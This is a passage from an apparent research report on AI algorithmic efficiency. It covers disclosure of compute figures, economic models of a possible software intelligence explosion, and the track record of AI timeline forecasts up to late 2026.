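Some of the evidence fits the first case. The later gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came entirely from small steps. Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, according to Mowshowitz. An outsider could have predicted that score from the trend line without knowing about the model's new architecture.

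However, Kimi K3's score is only one data point, and it measures the combined effect of compute and efficiency. A capability trend can stay straight while developers substitute one for the other. A company may train a larger model to stay competitive if methods improve less than expected, or use less compute if they improve more. A forecaster could then be right about capabilities and wrong about efficiency. OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss doesn't show that efficiency gains can be forecast either, because it was for a larger run with methods that were already fixed.

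The longer record fits the second case better. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Extrapolating from benchmark scores from before reasoning models, or from OpenAI's nearly flat losses before 2026, would have missed the faster progress that followed.

Ideas at one laboratory are not independent either. They compete for the same chips, and a better AI research assistant would help with all of them, so a good or bad year could affect every project. Averaging therefore makes small, steady gains predictable but does little to help predict large ones, which companies also have the most reason to keep secret.

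### What disclosure would help, and what it would cost

The most useful single figure would be the training compute of each major model, even rounded to one digit. Outsiders could use it to separate the effects of spending from those of methods, and could combine it with losses like the ones OpenAI released in November 2026. The date each training run finished would show how long models stay private and whether that delay is changing.

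Companies could also report a yearly compute multiplier, along with its reference recipe and scale. This would deal with the problem of several gains arriving together, since companies can report a total without naming the methods. It would take more work than publishing existing records, because companies would have to run old and new recipes side by side.

These disclosures would help rivals somewhat. Hindustan Times reports that Pachocki acknowledged OpenAI's loss figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand" but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. A multiplier could reveal more than a loss curve. If a company announced that it had made reinforcement learning eight times as efficient in a year, its rivals would know where to look and that the effort was worthwhile. A single figure for all methods and data combined would reveal much less.

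Publishing methods would be riskier than publishing compute totals, because it would help everyone train capable models with less compute, including people who want to misuse them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score already fell 50-fold in about two years. Epoch AI raises the possibility that, shortly after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. Forecasters don't need the methods, so the case for publishing compute totals is much stronger.

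Companies could instead show the details to outside investigators in confidence. In 2023, OpenAI planned to share more about GPT-4 with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh openness against competition and safety. METR's assessment of Anthropic went much further, but the public has to trust METR's judgment because of the redactions.

Another compromise would be to publish compute and efficiency figures a year late, when they would be less useful to rivals. Forecasters would get an accurate growth rate and could work out the hidden factor for any assumed current pace. But they would not learn of an acceleration until at least a year after it began.

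## Whether efficiency can outpace hardware: growth models and their assumptions

Effective compute grows through more hardware and better efficiency. Efficiency could become the larger source either by speeding up or because hardware growth slows. Hardware is much easier to measure. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips.

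Chip sales grow 2.5x a year, slightly slower than the 2.8x that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining efficiency. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown faster than either, at about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth of 2.8x a year accounts for 53% of the growth in effective compute if hardware grows 2.5x a year, and 39% if hardware grows 5x.

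### Money, power and chip supply

Leading developers can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had roughly 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4x a year while the world's total grew 2.5x, a combined share of 25% would reach 100% in about three years. Growth in the compute used for frontier training runs must therefore slow to the growth rate of the chip supply fairly soon, unless that rate rises.

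Money is one limit on the supply of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

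Electricity also limits hardware growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year and that their hardware costs had grown 1.9x a year. A data center that needs one gigawatt today would need 32 gigawatts after five more doublings, and all the AI chips in the world currently draw tens of gigawatts. Chip production is limited too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the scarce parts in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

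Counting only operations may understate what new chips add. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. If agents do a growing share of AI research, the 4.6x figure may better measure growth in the hardware available for that research.

None of these limits applies directly to efficiency. A better training method costs almost nothing to copy, and AI systems may increasingly do the research that finds such methods. Better AI would then find further improvements faster, which could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more hardware.

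### A model of software that improves itself

Whether such a runaway could happen depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Let S be algorithmic efficiency and Q the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The simplest model assumes that

S = Q^r

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. To double S, researchers must multiply Q by 2^(1/r). With r = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.7 times as much research as the one before, and with r = 1.2 it takes 1.8 times as much.

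If people do the research and their number stays constant, every doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

For r = 1.2 this factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. For r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. At r = 1 the doubling time stays constant, because the growing research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty.

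| r | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes six months | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35x | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00x | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89x | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71x | 8 days | 1.7 years |

If r is above one, an endless series of doublings takes a finite time, 55 months in the example with r = 1.2. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so the model must fail before then. Close to the threshold, the two outcomes look similar for years. Ten doublings, which make the methods about 1,000 times as efficient, take 7.2 years with r = 0.9 and 3.8 years with r = 1.1.

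Economists usually write the model as an equation for the rate of progress, following work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of S = R^λ / S^β

R is current research effort. The constant λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β. Duplication leaves the threshold at r = 1 but weakens the acceleration above it. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 6% less time than the one before.

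Efficiency can outpace hardware without runaway growth. If research effort grows by a steady factor each year, efficiency grows by that factor to the power r. To match hardware growth of 2.5x a year, research effort must grow 3.7x a year if r = 0.7, but only 2.1x if r = 1.2. A company that added researchers, human or artificial, faster than this could gain more from efficiency than from chips, even if r were well below one.

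### Published estimates of r

The same relationship can be used to estimate r from history. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if efficiency grew 3x a year and research effort grew 2.4x, r would be ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.25. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

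*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including those in a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
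| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below one, so they don't show whether progress would accelerate or fade. Chess programs and image classifiers are also only stand-ins for today's AI, and the estimates for language models depend on efficiency studies whose own intervals are very wide.

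Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, comes from efficiency growth of about 2.5x a year and staff growth of about 2.4x. The efficiency figure pools four sources, led by the fall in open-weight inference prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured from April 2024 to November 2025. The staff figures start earlier, in late 2022, and leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If that computing power made up half of research spending and grew 4x a year, total research inputs would have grown about 3.1x a year, and r would drop to 0.82.

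The choice of efficiency estimate matters even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates ranging from 1.5x a year for pretraining small models to 10x a year for all of a laboratory's methods together. With research inputs growing 3x a year, these estimates imply values of r between 0.37 and 2.1.

### When AI can do only part of the research

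In the basic model, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks that all have to be done, some by AI and the rest only by people. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the automated work, but the tasks left to people then hold up the research. When AI learns to do more kinds of task, this bottleneck eases, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one limits how fast research can go.

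Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks using METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Long tasks become rarer in METR's test suite at a rate that implies each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. After subtracting the part of the trend that came from more training compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for the spread of automation, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both need to exceed one.

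The 3.45 figure is probably too optimistic. If each doubling removes 60% of the remaining human-only work, the trend since 2023 would remove about 92% of it every year. But in late 2026, Anthropic's researchers were still telling METR that AI could not make the most important contributions alone. Much real research is also harder to check than METR's tasks.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span published evidence of poor quality. The draws are more useful for identifying which input matters most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress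 led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### How much AI has to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is today. The nine economists, two of whom work at METR, multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, r
- the proportional gain in research effort when a model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points a model gains when its effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7

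If the product is greater than one, AI progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about 3x a year. They estimate the third number at 6.5 points. For the product to exceed one, each extra point of capability would then have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

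The actual gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, each point would multiply productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold increase would imply a gain of about 4% per point.

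This result depends heavily on the other two numbers. If efficiency has been growing 10x a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below 9%. If capability rises by only 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, as it does among the larger Llama 3.1 models, the threshold rises to about 46%. The gain per point has also been increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current value. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled does not show that the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's chips and staff were also growing.

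In a July research note, METR (2026) described the calculation as very loose and a first draft. The two staff members who wrote the note are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They list many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at optimising training code and other easily checked work but improve more slowly at messier tasks. Measured efficiency could then grow very fast while the economic value of AI grew much more slowly.

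### Can labor replace compute?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A million AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same computers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. If research compute is K and labor, human or artificial, is H, a standard formula that gives them equal weight is

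research output = (½K^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose labor increases 1,000-fold while research compute stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | 32x |
| 2 | 266x |

When σ is below one, output has a limit no matter how much labor is added, whereas above one, more labor can keep compensating for the lack of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this to work out when a runaway is possible with AI researchers and fixed chips. If σ is above one, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly one and both inputs have equal weight, r must be above 2, because only half of the research input is growing. If σ is below one, a runaway is possible only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If that were so, progress would have accelerated even with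 a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to this by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes. The simplest version of the analysis gave σ = 2.58.

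Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Each operation became cheaper, but these experiments needed so many more operations that their cost rose faster than wages. With this change alone, the same data gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

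The data are not enough to show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs in the second analysis. The first result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. With a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1.

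The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, design them better and extrapolate from small ones. But the benefits of some of the most valuable methods appear only in large runs, and progress by METR's agents slowed sharply after their early gains on a very small model. Better efficiency reduces the compute each experiment needs. However, if the company also uses it to train more capable models, the experiments have to grow to match, and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

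Over several years, the supply of hardware would grow, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback together with technological feedback. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produced explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this growth if automation spread fast enough. The economic feedback makes a permanent shortage of compute less likely, but it depends on factories and power plants, which take much longer to build than software.

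### Harder ideas, hard limits and slow training runs

A constant r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. For example, developers can remove duplicate pages from their training data or correct the balance between model size and data only once, and the next improvement takes more work. But r may itself fall as the best ideas run out, and it is hard to tell from past progress when that will happen.

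Some gains have an obvious ceiling, such as a chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that uneven progress also limits gains. If a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles the efficiency of the whole process. AI might very quickly improve the steps that are easy to test, causing a growth spurt that ends when the other steps use most of the compute.

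Any given ability must also require some minimum amount of compute, whatever the method, though nobody knows how far today's methods are from that minimum. If it is a thousandth of what current methods use, efficiency can double only about ten more times, however large r is. Davidson and Houlden treat this distance, r, and the initial speedup from automation as the three factors that determine the size of a software intelligence explosion. They give a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. Even a thousandfold gain would have enormous effects, so a hard limit is a much stronger argument against endless growth than against a large jump.

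Time also limits progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, shows that progress cannot become infinitely steep if each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time. In the example with r = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 2.1 months, but the largest training runs take about three months. Developers could still gain efficiency between runs, such as through faster inference, but methods that need a new model would have to wait until that model is trained.

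*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "recursive reproduction number", which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below. When research is already very fast, the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration. In the model, sharing improvements can also push a group of companies above the threshold even if none would cross it alone. An estimate of r for one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry.

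### If compute stops growing

The growth model assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at any scale. If most gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the measured progress came from buying more chips, and that part would stop if developers stopped adding chips.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T = 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A further has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

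For a less extreme case, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses results from Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in training compute, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, a halving time of around seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved about 155-fold, a halving time of around 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, and everything else accounts for only about 2.6-fold over the eight years.

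That last figure is probably much too low. The experiments left out many recent methods, and the calculation uses a gain of only 2x for mixture of experts at every scale. Forethought cites later studies that estimate this gain at 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰. The new estimates strengthen the case that efficiency gains depend on scale, but they also show that the gains are larger than Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

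Scale dependence might even make a future explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute opens up a new set of possible improvements, and the set available at 10³² FLOP could be much richer than today's. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university groups already do.

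Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of r but argues that the effect is small. The effect's size depends on how much compute grows between the two methods being compared. Comparing a 2025 recipe with one from 2012 spans many years of compute growth, but Davidson expects AI companies to compare their newest methods with recent ones every few months.

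Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the company would report an efficiency gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3x. To find the gain without extra compute, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the relevant gain would be 2.5x. An r of 1.2 based on the first figure would fall to about 0.9, so comparing over a whole year still makes a considerable difference in this example.

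Measuring over shorter intervals reduces the error. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, it grows about 1.5x in three months, and the advantage of a new method as scale-dependent as the transformer would grow by about 17%. Most new methods depend on scale far less. Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for multipliers that a company measures every few months, but not for estimates of r based on a decade of published models.

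The reply also does not address whether researchers would run out of ideas at a fixed scale. A comparison at constant compute measures how much the new methods help, but researchers may have found those methods only because they had more compute for experiments that year. Davidson acknowledges guessing at how companies make their comparisons and asks them to publish the data needed for these calculations. The essential figures are how well the newest methods perform with the previous model's compute, and how much compute the older methods would need to match them.

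## How forecasters use efficiency estimates, and how past forecasts did

Most quantitative forecasts of AI compare the effective compute a future system would need with the amount developers will have. Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model has four inputs: spending on training, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress, and the compute needed to train an AI that matches people at an economically transformative task. Spending and prices determine the physical compute, and algorithmic progress multiplies it to give effective compute.

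The table shows three years of growth at different efficiency rates, assuming physical compute grows 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. The last column gives efficiency's share of the total growth, on a logarithmic scale.

| Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency gain | Physical compute gain | Effective compute gain | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.2x | 16x | 34x | 22% |
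| 3x | 27x | 16x | 420x | 55% |
| 10x | 1,000x | 16x | 16,000x | 72% |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, it contributes slightly more than hardware, and at 10x a year it contributes much more. For a developer whose training compute grows 5x a year, or 125x over three years, hardware would contribute more than efficiency at the 3x rate but less at the 10x rate.

The assumed rate of efficiency growth affects forecast dates less than it affects forecast compute. Suppose an ability requires 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Developers would reach it in 4.6 years if efficiency grows 3x a year and in 2.9 years if it grows 10x. If the ability requires a trillion times as much, they would reach it in 13.7 years at the slower rate and 8.6 years at the faster one. The efficiency rate therefore matters most in long-range forecasts, such as those made in 2020.

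### A fixed rate: the biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind, on transformative AI, which would have at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system would take with 2020 methods, using several biological "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs. For each anchor, Cotra assumed a fixed rate of efficiency progress, with the compute requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years (a gain of 1.2x to 1.4x a year) until the total gain reached a ceiling of between 100x and 100,000x. The rate did not depend on how many people or AI systems were doing research.

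Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers and from a 2013 survey of six other fields, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than these figures suggested, because large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that does not exist yet. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

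Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, concludes that this input caused most of the forecast's error. It draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated that it tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the predicted 3.6x, and efficiency accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

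Over five years, 30% a year compounds to 3.7x and 3x a year to 243x. The unadjusted 16-month halving time would have given 13x. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the error therefore came from relying on the image-classification figure and one third from assuming slower progress than it implied. The 3x figure is uncertain, but 30% a year is below even the slow end of the 90% interval that Ho and colleagues later published for language models.

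According to Astral Codex Ten, the image study misled Cotra because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and progress on hard targets can be ten times as fast. That is probably only part of the reason, because Erdil and Besiroglu found a difference that large only near the highest accuracy anyone had reached.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, later revised to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research, which brought the date forward by about ten years. Crox put newer growth rates into Davidson's version, which alone moved the date to 2034. Crox also raised the share of AI research that AI could already do, and the two changes together moved the date to around 2030.

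Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 tournament. About 30 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave figures that imply a halving time of 1.6 years for image classification. That is faster than Cotra's rate, but about half as fast as the 9-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu reported two months after the tournament closed. The superforecasters' figures are hard to compare with Cotra's because the superforecasters were predicting progress on a narrow benchmark up to 2030, while Cotra was predicting progress on a general ability up to 2100.

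With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. They expected faster efficiency progress than Cotra did, but this made little difference because they also expected spending on the largest training runs to double only every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. They thought a training run in 2024 would cost at most $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that costs had already passed that figure by 2023, so their error on spending outweighed their greater accuracy on efficiency.

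### Rates that respond to research effort

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the more careful model that the group built afterwards. In this model, efficiency grows faster when a company has more research labor, more compute for experiments or better judgment about which experiments to run, and more slowly as ideas get harder to find. The modellers use the length of the tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute has grown and how much more it must grow before AI can do all of a company's coding.

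The earlier model behind *AI 2027* left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so if AI permanently doubled research output, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, the boost to growth fades, and efficiency ends up ahead of its old path by a fixed factor. If β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find, is 0.65, that factor is 2^(1/0.65), or 2.9, which is about one year of progress at 3x a year. Correcting this omission and the overly high estimates of how much AI would help in the meantime made the group's median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Other changes, such as slower growth in compute and staff, added about three more years.

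The new model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects that one of them, which controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and takes efficiency as a direct input:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ / S^β

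L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the other tasks, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labor available for each one that remains. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches one.

Efficiency growth starts at 5x a year in January 2026, and the equation determines the rate after that. With the midpoints of Kwa's ranges for the other parameters, a fivefold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate to 35% of what it was, because ideas become harder to find. In the same year, more staff, compute and automation raise research output about 2.5-fold. The two effects nearly cancel, and efficiency growth slows from 5x to about 4x a year.

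The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and to how much effective compute it takes to automate more work. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties, yet fixes its starting rate at 5x a year while giving most of the other inputs a range. In a simplified calculation using the midpoints of those ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about two million times the effective compute. If compute grows 2.6x a year and the efficiency rate stays constant, automation reaches 99% in early 2033 at 3x a year, late 2031 at 5x, and mid-2030 at 10x.

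| Model | Starting rate | Later changes in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.2x to 1.4x a year, by judgment from older studies | None until a ceiling |
| AI Futures Project, since December 2025 | Fitted with the help of task lengths | Depends on research effort and difficulty |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 5x a year, by assumption | Depends on research effort and difficulty |

If efficiency depends on research effort, slower hardware growth can also slow efficiency progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, which rules out a runaway driven by software alone. Suppose compute growth falls from 2.5x to 1.6x a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency kept growing 3x a year, effective compute would still grow 4.7x a year. If efficiency growth also halved on that scale,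 effective compute would grow only 2.7x a year.

### The surprise of 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two methods of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods now in use gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but the methods feed into the same model of research progress, so an error in that model would affect all three. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

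Three months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI assistance alone had made progress 1.7x as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speedup that large by November 2026 had a probability of less than 4%.

Other forecasters had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

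| Forecast or estimate | Speedup | What sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | 1.15x to 1.3x | AI progress |
| Kokotajlo's model, August | under 4% chance of 1.7x or more | AI progress, because of AI |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x | Anthropic's progress |
| METR, October | about 2x (1.3x to 3x) | Anthropic's progress, all causes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | 1.7x | Anthropic's progress, because of AI |

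Greenblatt's range looks too low, but the evidence does not quite rule it out. If the true acceleration was 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. The evidence also comes from only one company.

Lifland and colleagues reran their model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7x speedup in November. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a 1.2x speedup in May. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

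The February date deserves the least weight. In Kokotajlo's version, the filter keeps only simulations from the most extreme few percent, and if the model failed because its structure is wrong, selecting its most extreme runs will not fix it. The filter also treats 1.7x as a known value, although METR's range for AI's contribution is about 1.2x to 2.6x. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, because small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot.

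Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) includes the objection that METR's public report "is missing too much" to support such conclusions. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### Too slow, too fast, or both

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model pushed the dates later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. A two-year shift in eight months suggests that the stated uncertainty should be wide.

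Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the same scoring, the speedup from AI assistance was only 17% of the prediction, as a discussion on the site Second Thoughts points out. By November, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group estimated that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal may be a real acceleration during 2026, but the new estimate also rests on a different kind of evidence, the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores.

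In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored many forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd found that their predictions for the next six months were fairly accurate if given six to 18 months to come true.

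Epoch AI reports that forecasters underestimated 2025 progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 81%, while the median forecast was 88%.

Forecasts based on benchmarks were much less accurate about real work. According to Naam, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI was 33 times shorter than benchmark trends implied, and 111 times shorter than *AI 2027* predicted. At Google, it was 41 and 114 times shorter. These figures are consistent with Todd's, because a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate how well AI with those scores will do at messy research.

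### Why the forecasts missed

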